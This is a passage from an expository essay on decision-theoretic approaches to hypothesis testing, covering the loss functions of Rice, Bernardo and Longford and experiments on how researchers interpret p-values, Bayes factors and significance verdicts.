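It also implies that testing in a small study can be worse than ignoring the data. A researcher who ignores the data and never declares anything has a loss of 0.025. Rice and Krakauer report that the conventional test does worse than this when it has less than a 12% chance of detecting the effect, and they call such a test "futile". With a standard error of 10 milliseconds, this happens if the true effect is below about 8 milliseconds. For a true effect of 5 milliseconds, the laboratory declares the wrong sign 0.7% of the time and nothing 92% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.030. An 80% chance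 of detecting the effect reduces the average loss to 0.005, a fifth of the loss from never declaring anything. This justifies the conventional 80% only for someone who thinks a study must reduce the loss fivefold to be worthwhile.

Psychologists who ask whether priming exists at all may find that the three-decision test answers a different question. The two studies, one with 40 participants and the other with 10,000, had the same p-value of 0.012, so under a flat prior each has a 0.6% chance of a wrong sign. The rule is to declare a positive effect both times, although the Bayes factor in the larger study favoured no effect by more than 4 to 1. These results are consistent because the test assumes from the start that the effect isn't zero. Someone who regards zero as a serious possibility needs to add a column for it to the table.

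### Fisher's "nothing"

Fisher took a test that failed to reach significance to mean that nothing could be concluded. Rice (2010), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher’s Approach to Testing*, turns this into a choice between reporting an estimate and concluding nothing. Unlike the three-decision table, Rice's losses depend on the size of the effect:

loss from reporting = (true effect − estimate)²

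loss from concluding nothing = γ × (true effect)²

Rice calls the first kind of loss inaccuracy and the second embarrassment. The number γ, which is at most 1, is how many units of inaccuracy the researcher would trade for one of embarrassment. (These formulas take zero as the value that nobody would mind missing.)

The best estimate to report is the posterior mean, m. If V is the posterior variance, the expected loss is V for reporting and γ(V + m²) for concluding nothing. The researcher should therefore report when

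m² / V ≥ (1 − γ) / γ

With γ = 0.21, the right-hand side is about 3.8, so the posterior mean must be about 1.94 standard deviations from zero. This is very close to the 1.96 required by a conventional test at the 5% level.

For a posterior mean of 25 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10, the expected losses are 100 for reporting and 152 for concluding nothing, so the laboratory should report. For a mean of 15 and the same standard deviation, they are 100 and 68, so it should conclude nothing. Rice also considers a researcher for whom missing an effect of 3 units is as bad as reporting an estimate that is off by 2. Then γ is 4/9 and, for the mean of 15, concluding nothing has an expected loss of 144, so that researcher should report the estimate, which has an expected loss of only 100.

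Rice motivates this kind of test with the search for genes that affect a disease. Geneticists report the interesting locations and check them with new data. In practice they make no comment on the other locations, rather than claiming that these have no effect. The option "nothing" describes what geneticists do here, and they could base γ on the value of a missed gene and the work needed to pin down a reported one.

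It describes other research less well. Rice writes that concluding nothing is inappropriate if the aim is a comprehensive summary of what is known, and that researchers with this aim should not use the loss function. At γ = 1 they would report an estimate whatever the data. Rouder and colleagues would also have the priming laboratory report whatever the data, but with a Bayes factor instead of an estimate.

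A reader's example in *Ken Rice presents a unifying approach to statistical inference and hypothesis testing*, a discussion on Gelman's blog, shows why the loss function should fit the question. A detector has so little background noise that, without a signal, the chance of recording any event is about one in a million. It records one event. Yet with a flat prior, the posterior mean m and variance V of the signal's rate are both 2, so m²/V is only 2 and the rule is to conclude nothing. The reader found this bizarre. Rice replied that the calculation was right, because one event gives little information about the *size* of the rate, and that someone who only wants to know whether there is a signal needs a different loss function.

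In the same discussion, Keith O'Rourke, another statistician, wanted Rice to say that the researcher draws no firm conclusions *for now*. The addition usefully makes clear that this kind of silence should end if better data arrive.

### A range of loss ratios

Schwaferts doubts that researchers usually know enough to supply exact numbers like alpha and γ. Scientists often simplify something they understand well, and an exact value can then be a reasonable idealization. But if they know so little that many values are equally plausible, picking one is arbitrary. Schwaferts and Augustin would let the researcher give a range for k and act only if the same action is best for every k in it.

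The priming laboratory has posterior odds of 6, so it should declare an effect if k is below 6.

| Plausible values of k | Best action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Declare an effect for every k | Declare an effect |
| 3 to 10 | Depends on k | Withhold the decision |
| 8 to 20 | Do not declare for any k | Do not declare an effect |

In the middle row, withholding a decision has no loss of its own. The set of best actions is empty, which means the laboratory hasn't specified enough to determine a decision. Schwaferts advises it to collect more data or find out more about the consequences. If new data had a Bayes factor of 2, the odds would rise to 12 and the laboratory could declare an effect. It could also declare an effect without new data if it learned that k was at most 5.

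The other inputs can have ranges too. If the prior odds lie between 1/2 and 1, a Bayes factor of 6 gives posterior odds between 3 and 6. The laboratory could then declare an effect if k ranged from 1 to 2.5, but no longer if it ranged from 1 to 5. Someone who admits uncertainty about several inputs will therefore withhold a decision more often.

Withholding is easiest to recognize when the two actions are to declare H1 and to declare H0. When the second action is merely not to declare H1, readers see a paper that doesn't claim an effect in both of the last two rows of the table. Similarly, patients deciding whether to take aspirin are not taking it until they make up their minds, so withholding has the same consequences as deciding against it. Using a range for k doesn't remove those consequences.

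A range is still much easier to give than a single number, and foundational researchers can sometimes justify a range. The laboratory that had to choose between running a replication and starting its main experiments had a k of 4 if it planned five experiments and 9 if it planned ten. If it expects to run between five and ten, k is between 4 and 9, so it should withhold a decision at odds of 6 and go ahead at odds of 10.

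Researchers with no particular use in mind for a result will find it hard to say where the range of k should end. If they can't rule out any k between 1/1,000 and 1,000, they must withhold a decision unless the odds are more extreme than 1,000 to 1. Narrowing the range to get an answer more often would make it as arbitrary as the range from 1/19 to 19 that underlies one of the ROPE rules. The method was designed for people who know roughly how bad an error would be, but these researchers don't know what an error would affect.

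They could instead use the range of k to represent their readers, for example from 2 for the least demanding to 9 for the most demanding. The laboratory would then declare an effect only when every reader could act on it. This would be a stricter form of Esarey's proposal to define a conclusion by what an overwhelming majority of scientists would accept. But readers also have different prior odds, so they would still need the Bayes factor.

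### The report as the action

The Spanish statistician José Bernardo observes in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) that a scientist can't normally be expected to have a clear idea of the utility of the results. He therefore takes the scientist's action to be choosing which probabilities to report. The scientist receives a score that depends on how much probability the report gave to the truth.

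Under a logarithmic score, a report that gives H1 a probability of q earns ln q if H1 is true and ln(1 − q) if H0 is true. Scores are never above zero, and a report of certainty that turns out to be wrong scores minus infinity. If the researcher's actual probability for H1 is P, the expected score is

P × ln q + (1 − P) × ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives P/q = (1 − P)/(1 − q), which holds only when q = P. The best report is therefore the researcher's actual probability, which is 6/7 for the priming laboratory.

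| Reported probability of H1 | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.75 | −0.445 |
| 6/7 (about 0.857) | −0.410 |
| 0.95 | −0.472 |
| 1 | minus infinity |

Some scores reward exaggeration. If the laboratory's score were the probability it gave to the truth, it would expect 0.755 from honestly reporting 6/7 and 0.857 from reporting certainty. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only the honest report gives the best expected score.

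Bernardo proved that the logarithmic score is special. Suppose that a scientist reports a whole distribution for an unknown quantity, such as the size of the priming effect. If the score is strictly proper, smooth, and depends only on the probability density the report gave to the true value, it must have the form

A × ln(density at the true value) + B

where A is a constant and B can depend on the true value but not on the report. A later exposition with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, defends the first condition as a way to discourage lying, but admits that the last is harder to motivate. It isn't obvious why a report that puts most of its probability at 14 milliseconds should do no better than one that puts most of it at 200, when the true effect is 15 and both give 15 the same density. With only two hypotheses the last condition rules nothing out, and other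 proper scores, such as one based on squared errors, lead to the same report of 6/7.

The researcher has now solved a decision problem without specifying a practical use for priming. Like Levi's epistemic utilities, the score rewards truth rather than practical results, but finding the best report doesn't require choosing a number like q in Levi's rule. The best report is 6/7 for any positive A and any B.

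The choice of score matters more when researchers plan experiments. Bernardo showed that maximizing the expected score amounts to maximizing the information an experiment is expected to provide. Birnbaum's geneticist preferred a (0.05, 0.05) test to a (0.1, 0) test because it was sure to give fairly strong evidence. With even prior odds and a report based only on the verdict, however, the (0.1, 0) test scores higher because it has a chance of giving conclusive evidence. Its expected gain in logarithmic score is 0.526, compared with 0.495 for the (0.05, 0.05) test. The geneticist could reasonably object that this is the wrong measure of a test's value for mapping chromosomes. To decide whether either test is worth its cost, somebody also has to choose A, which sets how much money a unit of information is worth.

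Bernardo extended the approach from whole distributions to estimates and tests. *Integrated Objective Bayesian Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Bernardo, 2010) describes the posterior distribution as the complete final product of Bayesian inference. Estimates and tests summarize it, and each is the solution to a decision problem that depends on a loss function.

This recalls Spanos's complaint that the best estimate changes with the loss. Sprenger (2012), in *The Renegade Subjectivist*, explains that Bernardo had a similar worry that the best estimate changes with how a quantity is expressed. Suppose the standard deviation of a set of scores is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Under squared-error loss, the best estimate of the standard deviation is 15, but the best estimate of the variance is 250, whose square root is about 15.8. A scientist who only wants to report how variable the scores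 are shouldn't get two answers.

Bernardo's remedy is an "intrinsic" loss, which measures how different the predictions of two models are. For a bell-shaped estimate, the loss from treating an effect as zero is

(true effect)² / (2 × standard error²)

If the true effect is 25 milliseconds and the standard error is 10, the loss is 3.125, the natural logarithm of about 23. This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio favouring the true effect over zero. Sprenger notes that Bernardo agrees with Fisher that it is a pretence to put a figure on the harm done by wrong conclusions in pure research, but that Bernardo still uses a loss function, taking its values from the models.

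The result is a loss measured in units of evidence, which suits someone who wants to know whether zero is compatible with the data. It doesn't measure how important an effect is, since treating an effect of 1 millisecond as zero has the same loss of 3.125 if the study is large enough to have a standard error of 0.4. A researcher who wants to reject zero must still decide how large an expected loss is too large.

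### Weak evidence and no decision

People who would rather not decide can accept all this mathematics and still reply that each way of saying nothing about H1 carries a loss, and somebody has to choose how large it is. Rice and Krakauer expect many users to adopt an alpha of 0.05 by default, although they hope that thinking about the trade-off will help people choose. It isn't always clear whether such thinking should make people more or less willing to conclude nothing. Rice suggests that a team that ran a large study because it was keen to know the answer should be less willing. Rice and Krakauer, however, see possible reasons to use a lower alpha in larger studies, which would make concluding nothing more common.

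The reply is weakest against Bernardo, because any strictly proper score leads to the same report. Bernardo may also disagree little with Rouder and colleagues. Lindley thought that people value inferences because they might act on them, but he still held that inference does not require considering any decision, since every decision about the effect needs the same probabilities. Calling the report an action changes little about what the laboratory should do. The remaining difference is that the logarithmic score leads to a posterior probability, which includes the laboratory's prior odds, while Rouder and colleagues would publish the Bayes factor so that readers can apply their own prior odds. A laboratory can satisfy both by stating its prior odds as well.

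A more useful distinction is whether strong evidence would end the silence. In the table's hypothetical example, a laboratory has odds of 6, and later 5,000, in favour of a positive effect over the alternative it is considering.

| Reason for giving no verdict | At odds of 6 | At odds of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong claim is 40 times as bad as silence | Silent | Declares an effect |
| k is somewhere between 3 and 10 | Withholds | Declares an effect |
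| No decision depends on the answer | Reports odds of 6 | Reports odds of 5,000 |

In the first two rows, the laboratory has a question it wants to settle but can't settle yet, and it declines to decide as a result of applying the loss function. In the last row, there is nothing for a loss function to compare.

A decision theorist could represent the last row by setting the loss from staying silent to zero, since a researcher who loses nothing by staying silent would never risk a claim. But this loss function would be built to fit the rule, with no reason for the zero except that it produces silence. It would also misdescribe the researchers, who think that their readers can use the odds without a claim, not that a wrong claim about priming is infinitely worse than none.

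Both reasons for not stating a decision can apply to the same laboratory. If the odds are 6 and the laboratory plans between five and ten experiments, it should withhold its decision about starting them, because k is between 4 and 9. It can still publish the odds now, along with the prior odds and the Bayes factor, while it works out how many experiments it can afford.

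## What happens when researchers report without deciding

Researchers who publish odds without a verdict depend on readers to use them sensibly. Rouder and colleagues expect that readers can, because people already understand odds. Critics of significance testing add that verdicts mislead readers. Experiments can test both of these claims about how people read research.

### How researchers read a p-value

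McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious*, asked researchers about an invented study of how long patients lived after a diagnosis. On average, patients lived 8.2 months in group A and 7.5 in group B. The researchers had to say which group had lived longer, "speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". The answer is group A whatever the p-value, but they often failed to give it when the p-value was 0.27. The respondents included authors from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and members of the editorial board of *Psychological Science*.

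One could object that this is a trick question, since researchers who see a p-value naturally assume they should comment on significance. McShane and Gal reply that this is their point. The objection is weaker against their second study, which asked what would probably happen to future patients. According to passages quoted in the linguistics blog post *a weapon of math destruction* (2017), researchers again made the error, but less often when they had to say which treatment they would choose.

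If the p-value of 0.27 is two-sided and the prior is flat, there is about an 86% chance that treatment A is better, so a patient with no other reason to prefer either treatment should choose A. Having to choose seems to have helped researchers notice this. This somewhat supports decision theorists, who want researchers to think about actions, although the choices were hypothetical.

Undergraduates without statistical training made fewer errors than the researchers. This suggests that training causes the errors, but Suzuki (2021), in *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking*, points out that nobody explained the p-value to the students, who may have ignored it. Professional training in statistics does not seem to prevent these errors. McShane and colleagues report that statisticians made the same kinds of error in a second set of experiments, reported in McShane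 and Gal's *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017).

### The drop at 0.05

Other experiments show researchers different p-values and ask how confident they are that an effect exists. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito found that the confidence of 19 psychologists and graduate students fell abruptly just above 0.05, a drop psychologists call the cliff effect.

An action should switch when the odds pass k, but a degree of confidence should change gradually. With a flat prior, as the p-value of a positive estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the probability that the effect is positive falls only from 98% to 97%.

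Averaging people's answers can exaggerate how many of them lose confidence sharply at p = 0.05. *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2001 study in which only 4 of 18 participants were very confident up to 0.05 and hardly confident at all beyond it. The other 14 lost confidence gradually.

Many reformers have recommended replacing p-values with confidence intervals, but intervals do not seem to remove the cliff. In a 2010 study of 172 researchers, about 21% of the responses to p-values had a cliff, compared with about 33% for intervals. A reader can turn a 95% interval back into a test by checking whether it contains zero.

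In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) studied whether displaying results differently would help. They showed 113 researchers the results of an invented drug trial in four formats and asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average drop in confidence between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06.

| Format | Drop in confidence |
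|---|---|
| Text with the p-value and interval | 0.19 |
| Ordinary plot of the interval | 0.23 |
| Interval with gradually fading ends | 0.10 |
| Interval drawn as a tapering "violin" | 0.13 |

The last two formats, which have no sharp edge at 95%, roughly halved the drop. The largest drops were among researchers in statistics and machine learning. The team recruited volunteers, partly through personal contacts and social media. The experiment measured only how participants felt about a single result, not what they would have written in a paper.

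The 0.05 boundary may even affect memory. Rao and Bye (2025), in *A "p < .05" Boundary Effect*, had 30 graduate students read short abstracts and later recall the p-values. On average, they remembered values below 0.05 as 4.6% smaller than they were, and values above it as 0.3% larger. For example, they remembered 0.042 as about 0.039. Rao and Bye suspect that dropping the words "statistically significant" won't undo the effects of training. Their experiment can't test this, because the abstracts contained those words and the study had no untrained comparison group.

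### Replacing the p-value

Muradchanian and colleagues made the most direct test of what Rouder and colleagues recommend. They showed some researchers ten p-values and others the ten Bayes factors that the same data would give, for an experiment with 250 people in each of two groups. Five of the pairs were:

| One-sided p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.7 |
| 0.008 | 3.4 |
| 0.032 | 1.03 |
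| 0.065 | 0.57 |
| 0.267 | 0.175 |

A p-value of 0.032 is significant by the usual standard, but by the corresponding Bayes factor the data favour neither hypothesis. Someone whose confidence in an effect drops sharply when the p-value rises from 0.032 to 0.065 is therefore reacting to a change from no evidence either way to slight evidence against the effect.

Two members of the team classified each person's answers without knowing which measure the person had seen. They found a cliff in 27 of 68 people who read p-values (40%) and in 7 of 60 who read Bayes factors (12%). The Bayes factor for a difference between the two groups was 140. So a few readers imposed their own cut-offs on Bayes factors, but most did not.

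The result is encouraging for people who want to publish Bayes factors, but it has limits. The team contacted 5,399 researchers and could use answers from only 139, all of whom said they were at least somewhat familiar with Bayes factors. Such people may be unusually thoughtful about evidence. The classifiers also set aside 11 people whose answers fitted no pattern, 9 of whom had read Bayes factors. If those 9 had a cliff and the other 2 did not, the cliff rates would be 39% for p-values and 23% for Bayes factors. Teachers have also taught students about 0.05 for decades, and a cliff might form at a Bayes factor of 10 too if journals began to require it.

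Suzuki tested a probability instead of a Bayes factor, on 517 members of the Irish public. They imagined being policymakers and decided whether to introduce a bus line to reduce traffic jams. Everyone saw the same cost and estimated range for the effect, but the statements about its uncertainty varied.

| Statement about the estimate | Share introducing the bus line |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant (p-value of 2%) | 82% |
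| Not statistically significant (p-value of 25%) | 39% |
| Correct with a probability of 95% | 91% |
| Correct with a probability of 68% | 83% |

The first and third statements describe the same uncertainty, and so do the second and fourth. Greater uncertainty reduced support by 43 percentage points under one wording and by 8 under the other.

Unlike the studies of confidence, this one asked for a decision, so a large drop is not necessarily a mistake. Suzuki says that there was no correct answer. If the p-values are two-sided and the prior is flat, the odds that the bus line helps at all fall from 99 to 7. On a simple view in which it either helps or doesn't, only people with a k between 7 and 99 should change their minds. The drop would then imply that 43% of one half of the sample and 8% of the other had a k in that range. The halves should have had similar losses, so the wording must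 have affected the decisions in some other way.

The experiment can't show which wording led to better decisions. "Correct with a probability of 68%" may have sounded more reassuring than it should. The participants were not researchers. The label "not statistically significant" always came with its p-value, so the effect of the label is hard to separate from the effect of the p-value.

Even readers who see only data may let their beliefs affect how they judge the evidence. *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* describes a survey of 623 biologists, who looked at ambiguous scatterplots with different labels. They tended to see a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one, and when the plot came with a small p-value. Prior expectations should affect what a biologist believes, but if they have already affected how strong the evidence looks, the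 biologist will count them twice.

### A journal that banned tests

In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* stopped publishing significance tests, after a year's notice. Its editors, David Trafimow and Michael Marks, said the procedure was invalid and hindered creative thinking. They wanted authors to rely on descriptive statistics, such as averages. The journal also banned confidence intervals, as Helske and colleagues note.

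The ban therefore went further than Rouder or McShane would, and McShane and colleagues write that they have no desire to ban p-values. A reader who learns that priming sped up responses by 10 milliseconds on average can't tell whether this is strong evidence without some measure of uncertainty. If the paper also reports 40 participants and a standard deviation of 63 milliseconds in their individual effects, the reader can calculate a standard error of about 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't report such details, the ban has removed the information needed to judge the evidence as well as the decision about significance.

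Ronald Fricker and colleagues examined the 31 articles that the journal published in 2016. They found several cases in which authors claimed more than their data would have supported if they had considered statistical significance, and readers mostly lacked the information to notice. These findings suggest that removing verdicts is risky if the journal requires nothing in their place. They don't show that the ban made authors less careful, because the review didn't measure how often authors overstated their results before it.

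The statistician Nicholas Longford agreed with the editors that testing had gone wrong but wanted a different remedy. In *On the failures of the null-hypothesis test*, he "wholeheartedly supports" the ban at one point but says elsewhere that the weaknesses of tests are not an argument for banning them. He objects that tests don't account for the consequences of the two types of error. Neither banning tests nor reporting descriptive statistics takes those consequences into account.

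Longford proposes that psychologists choose between "small" and "large" effects instead of between zero and non-zero. They must say where the boundary lies and how much worse one error is than the other. His "penalty ratio" is the loss from missing a large effect divided by the loss from treating a small one as large, so it equals 1/k. As Schwaferts and Augustin do for k, he accepts a range for both the boundary and the ratio, and he lets the psychologists act only if the same action is best across both ranges.

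Suppose a priming study finds an effect of 10 milliseconds with a standard error of 5. The psychologists think that the boundary is between 5 and 8 milliseconds and that k is between 1 and 4.

| Boundary | Odds that the effect is large | Best action if k = 1 | Best action if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 5.4 | Treat as large | Treat as large |
| 8 ms | 1.9 | Treat as large | Treat as small |

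Longford calls this an impasse. The psychologists have to think harder about the boundary or the losses, and he would prefer them to do so before they see any data, in case the results influence their answers.

His method can also show that a study isn't worth running, which a significance test would not. With a boundary of 5 and a standard error of 5, even an estimate of zero gives only a 68% probability that the effect is small. Someone who thinks missing a large effect is more than about 2.2 times as bad as mistaking a small effect for a large one should therefore treat the effect as large whatever the study finds.

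Longford assumes that the purpose of a test is to decide how to proceed, in research, business or elsewhere. He adds that if the consequences of error don't matter, the study is inconsequential. This assumption suits a laboratory deciding whether to start ten experiments on priming, but not a journal whose readers have different boundaries and values of k.

### Reports for readers who disagree

Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, put this difference into mathematical form. In their model, an analyst chooses a rule for turning data into a report, and readers with different prior beliefs see the report but not the data. There are two ways to score the rule:

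- its *decision risk* for a reader is the average loss if the reader has to adopt whatever the report recommends;
- its *communication risk* is the average loss if the reader updates their beliefs using the report and then makes their own best decision.

Their example is a trial of deworming drugs. Governments will use its results to set a subsidy, and the loss is the squared difference between the subsidy and the drugs' true effect on children's weight. Everyone agrees that the drugs can't reduce weight, but the treated children may by chance gain less weight than the untreated children. Should the analyst report the negative estimate or raise it to zero?

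When an estimate is negative but the true effect can't be below zero, reporting zero is always better if governments must adopt the reported number. If they can draw their own conclusions, the negative estimate is better, because a very negative estimate is stronger evidence against a large benefit than a slightly negative one, and reporting zero for both would hide that difference.

For example, suppose a government thinks effects of 0 and 0.4 kilograms are equally likely, and the trial has a standard error of 0.3 kilograms. The government's best subsidy is its average estimate of the effect after reading the report.

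| Trial estimate | Best subsidy after the full report | Best subsidy after a report of "zero" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 kg | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 kg | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The government knows that a reported "zero" can stand for any negative estimate, so it has to use the same compromise in both cases. It can do better with the full report, and it would never set a negative subsidy anyway.

Scientists seem to follow the second approach. In a 1996 trial that Andrews and Shapiro discuss, 15 children who took deworming drugs gained 0.9 kilograms on average, and 14 who took a placebo gained 1.0. The investigators did not raise this negative difference to zero, and neither did the investigators in the three other studies with negative estimates in a later review of 20 studies.

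Another of their examples is closer to the dispute over verdicts. Several treatments turn out equally promising in a trial. An analyst who has to choose one for everyone should pick at random, because "inconclusive" isn't an option. But a doctor who already had a slight preference for one of the treatments would rather know that the trial was a tie. Andrews and Shapiro prove that in this example every rule that is admissible for decisions is inadmissible for communication, and vice versa.

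The two ways of scoring do not always conflict. If all readers have the same beliefs and aims, the analyst can simply report their best decision. If the analyst wants to protect the worst-off reader, and the audience includes every mixture of its members' beliefs, a rule that does this best for decisions also does it best for communication. Andrews and Shapiro consider the decision model more suitable when one choice binds everybody, as when a committee decides where to point a shared telescope.

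The case for the full report assumes that readers know the analyst's rule and can update their beliefs correctly and without effort. The experiments on p-values give reason to doubt that assumption. If a government simply adopted the reported −0.5 and taxed the drugs, it would be acting as the decision model assumes, and the analyst should have reported zero to that government.

*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026) relaxes a related assumption by allowing the report to be imperfect. It sets limits on how much readers can lose when they treat an analyst's approximate posterior distribution as exact. Its readers are still Bayesians who make the best decision for the distribution they receive, so the model leaves out readers who judge a result only by whether it passes the 0.05 threshold.

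### Which results a journal should print

In Frankel and Kasy's model, a journal weighs the value of a result against the attention it takes to read, and readers who don't see the result act on what they already believed.

Suppose doctors avoid a treatment because they expect it to shorten life by one month on average, with a standard deviation of two months. A trial with a standard error of two months would move their expectation halfway from a one-month loss to the trial's estimate.

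| Trial estimate | Doctors' new expectation | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | −0.5 | None, since they still avoid the treatment |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 0.5 months per patient |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 1.5 months per patient |

If the attention an article takes is worth half a month per patient, the journal should print only estimates above 2, one standard error from zero. If it is worth a month and a half, the cut-off is 4, or two standard errors. A significance threshold can therefore make sense for a journal even though it would be a poor way to describe the evidence in any one article.

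The policy inflates the published estimates. If the true benefit is one month and the journal prints only estimates above 4 months, the average printed estimate will be about 4.9 months. Doctors who take it at face value will expect nearly five times the real benefit. Those who combine it with their prior will expect about 1.9 months. They will be too optimistic about this treatment, but right on average over many treatments if the prior is accurate.

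The cut-off also depends on what readers want. Suppose psychologists have no action in mind and only want a good guess at the size of the priming effect, judged by squared-error loss. A result is then worth publishing if it moves their guess far enough in either direction. If they expect 10 milliseconds, and a new study would move them halfway to its estimate, a journal that requires a shift of more than 5 milliseconds should publish only estimates below 0 or above 20. A null result that the medical journal would ignore could be among the most useful to psychologists.

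This calculation assumes that the journal knows its readers' beliefs and aims, and that space or attention is scarce. Scarcity is a good reason to select articles, but it doesn't require authors to declare that an effect exists.

### Evidence about verdicts and about inference

The experiments fairly strongly support the claim that significance verdicts mislead trained readers, but whether removing verdicts helped depended on what replaced them. Bayes factors did better than p-values among researchers who knew how to read them, while ordinary intervals did no better, and banning tests left some readers with too little information to judge the papers' claims. None of these studies followed laboratories for years to see whether those that published evidence without verdicts made more discoveries or fewer mistakes.

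No experiment of this kind could settle whether inference is by nature a decision. Even if every reader of a Bayes factor had lost confidence smoothly, Berger and Wolpert could say that the number was valuable only because somebody might use it. Rozeboom could likewise maintain his view if every reader had imposed a cut-off at 10, by saying that they should have adjusted their beliefs instead.
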